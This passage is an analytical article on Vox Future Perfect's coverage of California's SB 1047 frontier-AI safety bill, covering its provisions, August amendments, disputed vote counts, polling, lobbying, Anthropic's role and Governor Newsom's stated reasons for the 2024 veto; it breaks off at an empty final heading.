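# Vox Future Perfect on Newsom's 2024 Veto of California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047

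## What was SB 1047, and what did Vox publish about it?

The Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, was a California bill intended to reduce the risk that the most expensive AI models would help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Its main duties applied to developers of "frontier models" (the most capable models of their time) that cost more than $100 million to train. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

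The news site Vox covered the bill in Future Perfect, a section it launched in 2018 to report on large and often neglected problems, from global poverty to the risks of advanced AI. Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel wrote most of the section's stories about the bill. Piper was a senior writer who had covered AI risk for years, and Samuel writes about ethics and technology.

Future Perfect had indirect ties to two AI companies that took different positions on SB 1047. In an August 2024 article on the AI company Anthropic, Samuel disclosed that a foundation belonging to an early Anthropic investor helps fund the section, and that Vox Media, the site's owner, has a partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic told Newsom in a letter that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large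 AI models*. The disclosures are not evidence that money shaped the coverage, but they are relevant to weighing Vox's support for the bill.

### Vox's coverage from June to September

The first of the four main pieces, *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked* (Piper, 2024), was published in June 2024. It asked who should be liable when an AI system contributes to mass deaths, and defended the bill against claims that it would destroy California's tech industry. In July, Piper interviewed Wiener and asked him to respond to the main objections to the bill. Samuel's August article used Anthropic as an example to argue that market pressure makes it hard for any AI company to put safety first.

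Vox published the fourth piece, now headlined "California's governor has vetoed a historic AI safety bill", on 31 August, two days after the Legislature had finished with the bill, and updated it on the day of the veto. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended the earlier version in *In Support of SB 1047*, while the bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision, and credited it to Piper, Samuel and their Vox colleague Dylan Matthews. The updated article still contains the phrase "if Newsom gives it the green light", so at least part of its analysis predates the governor's reasons for the veto. It is better read as an explainer with news of the veto added than as a considered reply to Newsom.

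Vox's reporting also has a small place in the bill's history. In June an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections, which were added to Wiener's bill. The Markup (2024) noted that the recommendation came soon after an open letter from Google and OpenAI workers, and after Vox had reported on the exit agreements OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign.

### What the bill would have required

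The bill's duties applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, using computing that cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model could also come under the law if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* gives the same two sums. The bill applied wherever a developer was based. Wiener told Piper that a developer in Miami would have to comply unless it was willing to stop doing business in California.

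Bloomberg Law's *California Passes AI Safety Bill That Divided Tech Leaders* (2024) summarised the bill's central duty as taking "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage. The harm from an AI system defaming someone or losing a customer's savings would have fallen far below that threshold.

The Legislature's digest of the final text, available on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), lists the duties the bill would have placed on developers. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would have had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model remained available plus five years, and give the attorney general access to it. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using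 it beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and report every safety incident.

Some provisions covered more than the developers. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. Employees, including those of contractors and subcontractors, could have told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk, and the bill would have barred their employers from stopping them or retaliating. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved yearly regulations updating the definition of a covered model. If the Legislature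 provided the money, a consortium would also have drawn up plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

SB 1047 made the attorney general responsible for enforcement, with the power to sue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), a developer could be held liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

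### What changed in August

Wiener rewrote parts of the bill in August 2024, partly on Anthropic's advice. The two versions of the digest on CalMatters show how the text changed.

| | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division | Statement of compliance, to the attorney general |
| Risk that barred release | That the model "can cause or enable" critical harm | That it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
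| Use barred at that risk | Commercial or public use | Any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Who could sue | Attorney general or Labor Commissioner | Attorney general |
| State oversight | A board, plus a division to review certifications and charge fees | A board that approves regulations |
| CalCompute | Consultants to create a public cloud platform | A consortium to draft a framework for one |

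The largest concession limited when the state could sue. KQED reported that Wiener removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, though the wording about imminent threats left some room to act early. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, complained in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that developers no longer had to give assurances that their models would not be harmful and needed only to take "reasonable care".

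The amendments weakened enforcement, and accounts at the time mostly described them as a retreat. But two of the changes made the bill stricter. Audits would begin two years earlier, and the ban on risky use now covered a company's private use of its own model. Under the earlier wording, a developer could have kept a dangerous model off the market but continued to use it in-house.

### The votes

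The Senate passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly voted on the amended version on 28 August, but published counts differ. Vox gives 48 to 16. The Los Angeles Times reported 41 to 9, as did Ghaffary (2024) in a Bloomberg report from the evening of the vote. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave 41 to 7, and Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gave 45 to 15. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gave 49 to 15.

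Vox was right. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. The most likely reason for the lower figures is that reporters took them from a running tally, since 41 is the bare majority a bill needs in the 80-seat chamber and members can add their votes afterwards. This is a guess, because none of these outlets explained its number.

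The word "bipartisan", which Wiener's office used, also needs qualifying. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill, and seven Democrats voted against it. Thirteen members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote on it. The Senate approved the amended text the next day by 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The noes in the Senate rose from one to nine over the summer, while the bill became milder on the whole and the campaign against it grew louder.

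### Is an AI assistant a car or a search engine?

In her June column, Piper asked whether an AI assistant is more like a car or a search engine when it comes to liability. If a company sells a car far more dangerous than other cars, does no safety testing, and people die, it will probably have to pay damages. If it builds a search engine whose top result is a set of instructions for mass murder, and someone follows them, it probably will not. The difference is due in large part to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people publish.

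Piper leaned towards comparing AI to a car. She wrote that many of the bill's critics seemed to assume that a developer whose AI had helped to kill large numbers of people would not be liable under existing law. She thought this was probably wrong, and quoted Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, who had told the AI researcher Andrew Ng that anyone who fails to put reasonable safeguards in a dangerous product already has "a ton of liability exposure". This is ordinary negligence law, under which an injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. By Piper's account, SB 1047 spelled out what reasonable precautions were and did not create a new kind of liability.

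Piper also argued that if Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were right to dismiss the catastrophic scenarios, the disasters would never happen and nobody would have to pay for them. This is true of damages but not of compliance costs, because a developer has to pay its auditors whether or not anything goes wrong. She more or less conceded this, writing that if she sided with the half of machine learning researchers who dismiss such risks, she would think the bill a pointless burden and oppose it.

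Wiener made a similar case in the July interview. He had rejected a licensing scheme, so no developer would need an agency's permission to release a model. He had also rejected strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker was careful. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, whereas anybody can sue under existing tort law. He concluded that existing liability was "profoundly broader" than anything he was adding.

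That comparison is accurate but incomplete, because the attorney general's suits would have been in addition to private ones. Wiener also didn't fully answer Piper's opening question about who decides what counts as an unreasonable risk. In practice, the attorney general would have decided first, and then a judge.

More important, negligence law mostly applies after someone has been hurt. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers years earlier, at the start of training, and those duties could have changed how the old law worked. One commenter on Aaronson's post argued that courts would use companies' filed safety plans to judge what was reasonable, so each company's best defence would be to do what all the others did. Every company would then share any flaw in the common plan. This prediction is speculative, and common standards are useful when they are good. But the risk would remain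 even if Piper was right that the underlying liability was old.

Open models were the hardest case because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can alter the models and remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. In June, Piper called it reasonable to worry that the original developer might be liable for what a stranger did with an altered copy, and that large companies might decide it was legally safest to publish nothing. Wiener told her in July that he had amended the bill in response. Developers would not have to be able to shut down copies that had left their possession, and they would no longer be liable for a model that someone else had changed substantially, because it would count as a new model.

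The final text drew that second line at $10 million of fine-tuning. Aaron Roth, commenting on Aaronson's post, asked whether a developer now had to assess every model someone could make from its own for $9.9 million. Another commenter, Nick Moran, pointed out that the bill also covered other changes, such as combining a model with other software, and set no spending limit on those. He concluded that it effectively outlawed publishing a covered model's parameters. Aaronson replied that removing the clause would gut the bill, because stripping a model's safeguards had proved trivial. He said that if a developer knew its model could help an amateur start a pandemic once the safeguards were off, discouraging publication was "the intended effect". Piper took much the same view of models that dangerous. The disagreement is over less dangerous models, and over how broadly a cautious legal department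 would interpret the word "unreasonable".

### Did the bill "do fairly little"?

The veto article says that SB 1047 "proposed to do fairly little". Many of the bill's supporters agreed. The law professor Lawrence Lessig titled his 2024 article *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Aaronson thought the bill did "remarkably little", and listed what he saw as its main provisions: notice to the government with a safety plan, whistleblower protection, and the possibility of a lawsuit after a catastrophe.

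Aaronson's list omits about half of what is in the final text. It leaves out the yearly audits, the shutdown capability, the incident reports, the duties on data centres, the new state board and CalCompute. It also leaves out the ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which limits what a company may do rather than what it must file.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, made this complaint the day after the veto in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called it "a sweeping bill", although its proponents often described it as light touch. He said its major provisions included customer checks at data centres, an auditing industry created by law and a regulator to oversee that industry, but that only liability had received much public debate. News reports were closer to his description than to Vox's. MPR News' *California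 Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024) described the bill's rules as the most far-reaching in the country, although there were few other AI laws to compare them with in 2024.

Vox's phrase is wrong as a description of what was in the bill, but easier to defend as a description of the burden on developers. The bill applied to only a handful of companies, required no licence, and by Wiener's account largely wrote into law what those companies had already promised to do. A developer that was keeping its promises would have had to change little, though it would have lost the freedom to break them. Wiener had given Piper a better description in July, when he told her that SB 1047 was "a big bill" but "not hardcore".

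## How did Vox explain the opposition to the bill?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though it had passed both houses by large majorities and Californians favoured it by 54 to 28 percent in a poll that supporters and an opponent had designed together. Vox attributed the veto to industry lobbying, pressure from members of Congress, confusion over earlier drafts, false claims about the bill, and a deeper dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

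### How popular was the bill?

The poll came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, and Dean Ball, the policy writer who had called the bill sweeping. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the two sides wrote the questions together because critics had attacked earlier polls. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September, so Vox must have added the result when it updated the article.

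In the first question, the pollsters listed the bill's main requirements and gave one argument from each side. Opponents argued that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, while supporters argued that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Given that description, 62 percent of voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The pollsters then presented more arguments and asked voters which side they agreed with. Supporters led 54 to 28, and Vox reported this result rather than the larger lead from the first question. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the lead narrowed to 48 to 33.

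The 77 percent that Piper cited in July is weaker evidence. In her interview with Wiener, Piper (2024) called the bill "wildly popular everywhere except in Silicon Valley" and cited "one poll" for the number. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has also written for Vox, reported in The American Prospect that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, had commissioned the poll. According to David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), interviewers told 800 likely voters that companies would have to test powerful AI systems and add reasonable safeguards if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. They gave no argument against the proposal and did not mention audits or costs.

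The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite slant. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reported that 46 percent of 1,005 likely voters opposed the bill and 28 percent supported it. His firm had first told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. It then described SB 1047 as a law under which small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and did not mention catastrophes.

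The Chamber told Lovely that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. The sum is roughly right, since the attorney general could have sought 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. But most people would not call a company that can spend $100 million training one model a small startup.

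| Poll in 2024 | Who was behind it | What voters heard | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | A co-sponsor's lobbying arm | Safety duties and dangers, no objections | 77% | Not given |
| Rosenblatt, August | Chamber of Commerce | Fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Both sides | The bill's duties and one argument from each side | 62% | 25% |

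A margin of error of three or four points, which covers chance in who answers a poll, does not account for differences this large between questions. Many voters were probably hearing about SB 1047 for the first time and judged whatever description they got.

The joint poll is the best of these, and it supports Vox's view that the public leaned towards the bill. It gives less reason to find the veto puzzling, because AIPI acknowledges that AI is "less salient as a political issue than other topics", and a governor risks little by vetoing a bill that people like but won't base their votes on. The companies and investors who disliked the bill were paying close attention.

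### Did lobbying decide the outcome?

Vox pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which hired Newsom's friend Jason Kinney to lobby for a veto. The American Prospect gave the same account, citing Fast Company. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) had already described how Kinney advised Newsom while companies paid his firm to influence the governor and his staff. Newsom had broken the state's pandemic rules by attending Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry, a restaurant in Yountville.

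Other opponents had connections too. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, formally lobbied in California for the first time and hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) doesn't name Kinney, but lists Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, among the bill's wealthy opponents. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, described Andreessen Horowitz's campaign as the loudest but perhaps not the most influential. It put more weight on Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021.

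In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, thanked Andreessen Horowitz's Martin Casado for organising the community. He also thanked the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, Y Combinator's Garry Tan and several others, but did not name Kinney or Conway. A few months later, Casado told Fortune (2024), "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias, right?"

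The lobbying is well documented, but the best evidence that it influenced Newsom is circumstantial. Catie Stewart, who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering tech donors is frightening for anyone considering a presidential run. But Newsom had favoured the industry for years. He had already rejected limits on self-driving trucks, and The Markup reported that he warned at an AI symposium in May that overregulation could put California in "a perilous position". California also depends heavily on income tax from the tech industry. Politico called the veto "one of Newsom’s least surprising moves of the year".

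Newsom may have given in to lobbyists, or he may have agreed with them from the start. These facts fit both explanations, and the second seems at least as likely. Lobbying could still have mattered by showing him how much trouble signing the bill would cause, but none of this reporting shows that he would otherwise have signed it.

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren told him it had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). The next day, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a statement quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. According to The American Prospect, this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow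 Democrat.

People looked for a motive behind Pelosi's opposition to the bill. Politico reported a widespread view that she wanted to weaken Wiener, who was interested in her seat and might have to run against her daughter for it. Lovely noted that Pelosi's household held between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Both are reasons for suspicion, but neither is evidence of why she opposed it. She might also have done so simply because she represented San Francisco, where many of the bill's opponents worked.

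Whatever her motive, the Assembly passed the bill 12 days after her statement. If the pressure from Congress worked, it worked on Newsom.

### Were the critics attacking the wrong bill?

Vox argued that some of the criticism applied to earlier, stronger versions of SB 1047, and that some, such as claims about felonies and mandatory standards, was false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, mostly supports this.

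The felony claim came from a clause that, until August, required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which is a felony in California. Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was wrong even under the old text. Perjury means knowingly stating something false as true, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not have counted.

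Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but pointed out that executives would be swearing to estimates of risk, which are inherently uncertain. Their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, so the certificates would become less informative. Wiener removed the clause later that month.

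According to Brookings, the bill set broad requirements and left each developer to design its own safety plan, rather than prescribing detailed technical standards. But the attorney general could have sued over harm or an imminent threat if a plan fell short of the industry's best practices, according to The American Prospect.

Another common complaint was that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use. The bill's earlier text required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty.

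The critics had a stronger case against the "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, claimed the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI, because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The amendment Wiener had described to Piper did not resolve the problem. Brookings found that one clause limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, while another still applied it to any covered model. Wiener did not fix this conflict until August.

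Confusion about old drafts therefore explains some bad arguments, but not why the opposition continued after the drafts changed. Casado dismissed the August amendments as "window dressing", Columbia Journalism Review noted, and his firm kept fighting the bill.

### A test of whether AI is dangerous

In June, Piper had suggested that the bill demanded too little to explain the fury it caused. She concluded that it had become a "litmus test" for whether AI might be dangerous and should be regulated for that reason. The veto article made the same case.

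Leading AI researchers were divided. Of the three often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed SB 1047, while LeCun said that "regulating basic technology will put an end to innovation" and that the bill addressed science-fiction risks. Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Piper wrote that surveys found researchers split almost evenly, and that she had never covered a scientific controversy with so little agreement on its central question.

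This is the most persuasive of Vox's explanations, partly because it doesn't assume bad faith. As Piper had conceded, the bill would look like a pointless burden to anyone who dismissed the risks. Such a person could have opposed it without having any investments to protect. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly concluded that both camps generally wanted innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely and how near the harms were. It asked opponents to be explicit about the harms they expected, and supporters to say how far they would go in slowing development.

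The test did not predict everyone's position, though. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, and Astral Codex Ten quotes Ball's observation that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. He thought they simply disliked AI. The entrepreneur Jeremy Howard opposed the bill because he expected that only large corporations could afford to comply, which would give them more power over the technology. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could oppose the bill for the same reason.

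### Samuel's article on Anthropic

Anthropic was the most awkward case because it warned about catastrophic AI risks and still tried to weaken the bill. Samuel wrote about the company in August, before the amendments. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so she treated it as a test of whether good intentions can survive in the AI industry.

Anthropic wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, and to stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Samuel that this was like forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to require clinical trials. He also accused the company of proposing amendments that would send the bill back through several committees, each of which could kill it. Anthropic replied that the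 existing draft could make America less competitive, and that it wanted a bill that focused on frontier safety and could adapt as the technology changed.

Samuel argued that market incentives would defeat Anthropic's good intentions even if they were sincere. Training frontier models takes enormous sums, so even a cautious company needs investors such as Amazon and Google, and it has to keep up with rivals who may be less cautious. She concluded that government had to change the market's incentives because no company could do it alone.

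Other evidence supports this view. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that voluntary rules would work until AI came close to human level, when competition would override them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Markup that he had seen a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He did not trust the company to follow its own rules when a lot of money was at stake.

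Anthropic's next steps fit only part of Samuel's argument. The company got most of what it wanted, including the limit on early lawsuits, which Brookings said "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. It then told Newsom in its letter that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Ghaffary reported that the company considered the requirements feasible. After the veto, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill "a promising first step", according to KQED.

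A company driven entirely by market pressure would have had little reason to write that letter, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. But the letter does support Samuel's conclusion. Caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when the law requires it of competitors too, so a careful company has good reason to accept a rule that applies to everyone.

### The opponents' best case

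Vox gave more attention to how opponents campaigned than to their strongest arguments. The best of these was the worry that developers could be liable for open models that others had altered, which Andreessen Horowitz's Anjney Midha raised in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). Brookings noted that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model was unreasonable, no matter how carefully the developer had trained it.

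The bill could have hurt startups indirectly, although supporters usually answered that small companies had nothing to fear because it covered only very expensive models. Startups build on models that larger companies give away, such as Meta's Llama, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times. If Meta decided that publishing was too risky, those startups would lose a free foundation for their products, even though the law didn't apply to them.

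Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The best open models in late 2026 are Chinese, but SB 1047 can't be the reason because it never took effect.

Opponents also called the bill's language too vague, Fortune (2024) reported in July. The bill did not define an "unreasonable risk", and Andreessen Horowitz added that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. Supporters could reply that courts have judged "reasonable care" for centuries. That is a good answer in principle, but the first developer to face a jury would not have known how it would apply the standard to a frontier model.

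Finally, many opponents wanted Congress to set the rules. Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because its burden on trade between states would far outweigh its benefits to California. But the firm put those benefits at "essentially nil", so its legal argument depended, like the rest of the debate, on whether the risks were real. The preference for national rules is easier to agree with. Anthropic (2025) later said that it preferred them too, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached a consensus. Wiener had made much the same point in 2024.

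Voters' answers again depended on the question. When Rosenblatt asked which level of government was best placed to handle AI safety, 51 percent chose the federal government and 25 percent chose the states. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead and 34 percent still wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government.

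## Did Vox read Newsom's reasons for the veto correctly?

When Vox updated its article on the day of the veto, it wrote that Newsom had "oddly" justified his decision by arguing that the bill did not go far enough. It quoted his warning that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because the bill left out smaller models. Newsom did make this argument, but he also complained that the bill would burden harmless uses of AI and threaten innovation, and that it lacked a scientific basis.

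### What did Newsom write?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, treated the threshold for regulation as key to the debate. A law can select models by the cost and amount of computation used to train them, as SB 1047 did, or by their actual risks, whatever their size. The first method is much easier to apply, because a company knows its training budget before it has a model to test. But spending is only a rough guide to danger, and Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but not that it would have approved yearly updates to the definition of a covered model, which was how the bill addressed this problem.

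Newsom next made the argument Vox quoted, that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. This worry is reasonable, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes expected dangerous abilities to reach small models this way. But a gap in a law's coverage is usually a reason to extend the law later rather than reject it. Newsom's sentence about small models also ended with a warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which is an argument for regulating less.

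He then objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. On this view, the bill would regulate a large model that answered customers' questions but not a small one that helped run a power grid.

Mowshowitz replied that SB 1047 regulated whether a developer could safely release a model, not the model's functions, so a shop that used the model to answer emails would have had no new duties. He is right about the shop, but the developer would have had to comply even if all its customers were shops. His stronger objection is that a general-purpose model can do many jobs, and a developer that publishes the parameters can't control which ones people choose. Rules about high-risk uses would do little to stop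 someone who wanted to build a biological weapon.

Newsom also refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but he seems to have meant a study of how quickly AI's abilities are growing and what dangers they are likely to bring. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He pointed out that leading AI experts had helped write it. Their involvement is evidence of expert support, but it doesn't show what evidence the experts had.

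*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) cited a more specific warning from Anthropic, which had worked with specialists in biodefence and cybersecurity. Anthropic said that serious misuse might become possible within one to three years. However, in the podcast discussion *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Ball, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier said that it was unclear which tests would reveal whether a model could cause a critical harm. Newsom's demand for evidence was therefore a better argument against the bill's testing duties than against having a law.

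Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", although requiring such protocols was the core of the bill he vetoed. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. Lofgren and many of the bill's other opponents disagreed with him on this and wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

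Only the argument about small models is purely a complaint that the bill covered too little. The argument about deployment is partly that and partly a complaint about unnecessary burdens, while the demand for evidence would apply to a bill of any breadth. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) shows how easily a summary could go wrong, because despite the headline, its opening sentence reported that Newsom had found the bill "insufficiently broad". Wiener also complained that Newsom had criticized the bill for going too far and not far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, because a law that selects the wrong targets can be too broad and too narrow at once.

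Vox therefore reported about half of Newsom's case. It had some excuse, because his own office stressed the same half. The Office of the Governor of California said in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution".

### Did anyone believe him?

Piper was much blunter outside Vox. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, she asked whether "one single person in the state of California" believed this was Newsom's real reason. She wrote that there were reasonable arguments for and against the bill, but this wasn't one of them, since exempting cheaper models made it easier for startups to enter the market. She concluded that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists" and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too.

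Mowshowitz agreed that a lower threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, called his reasoning "nonsensical" because a broader law had even less chance of passing. Transformer's argument shows that a veto was a poor way to get a broader law, but Newsom could still have wanted one. Mowshowitz's argument is harder to answer, because startups were already fighting a bill that mostly exempted them and would have had more reason to fight one that didn't.

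Other commentators treated the veto as a choice between ways of regulating AI, but they did not defend the argument about small models either. Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, believed Newsom's promise to regulate AI further. He supported the veto because he thought the bill attempted too much, but the idea of regulating AI by its uses alarmed him. He argued that lawmakers tend to define "high stakes" so broadly that it covers most of the economy, and that an executive order from Newsom already required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI.

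Ng, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, welcomed the veto for nearly the opposite reason. He thought the bill's basic mistake was to regulate a technology rather than its applications, and he praised Newsom's call for evidence. Kohler and Klaus, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, accepted that Newsom shared the bill's aims and wanted a different approach, but they defended much of what he had rejected, including mandatory safety duties and outside audits.

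These writers give reasons to think some of Newsom's arguments were good, or at least that he meant to regulate AI in some way. They offer little evidence that those arguments were why he vetoed the bill. Mowshowitz reports that he thought one person believed Newsom's explanation, until that person told him they were defending only the promise of future regulation. What Newsom said and did around the time of the veto is better evidence of his reasons.

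### What had Newsom said before the veto?

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill on stage at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. His interviewer was Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

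Newsom said he was worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He wanted to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and said, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" He also called some other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024).

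Newsom repeated two of these themes in the veto message. He contrasted demonstrable risks with speculative ones and preferred bills aimed at particular problems, so he did not invent those reasons on the day of the veto. But the message did not mention open source, his most specific worry at Dreamforce, and neither report of that event mentions him complaining that the bill left out small models. By Mowshowitz's account, the bill's chances on the betting market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent the day Newsom spoke at Dreamforce. Traders evidently didn't think he was holding out for a tougher bill.

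Mowshowitz accused Newsom of contradicting himself by worrying about the "little guy" and then objecting that the bill exempted small developers. This is slightly unfair. The open models at issue included very large ones, such as Meta's, and someone could worry both about losing those and about dangerous small models. But covering small models would have made the chilling effect worse, because it would have brought more startups and academics under the law. Nancy Pelosi didn't think Newsom wanted that. She thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate".

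The Dreamforce remarks are imperfect evidence too. TechCrunch suggested that Newsom might have been trying to please an audience of technology workers. Newsom also hinted that people had exaggerated how quickly the bill would disrupt the industry, and said he felt a responsibility to address some of the "more extreme concerns" about AI.

### Did he prefer to regulate uses?

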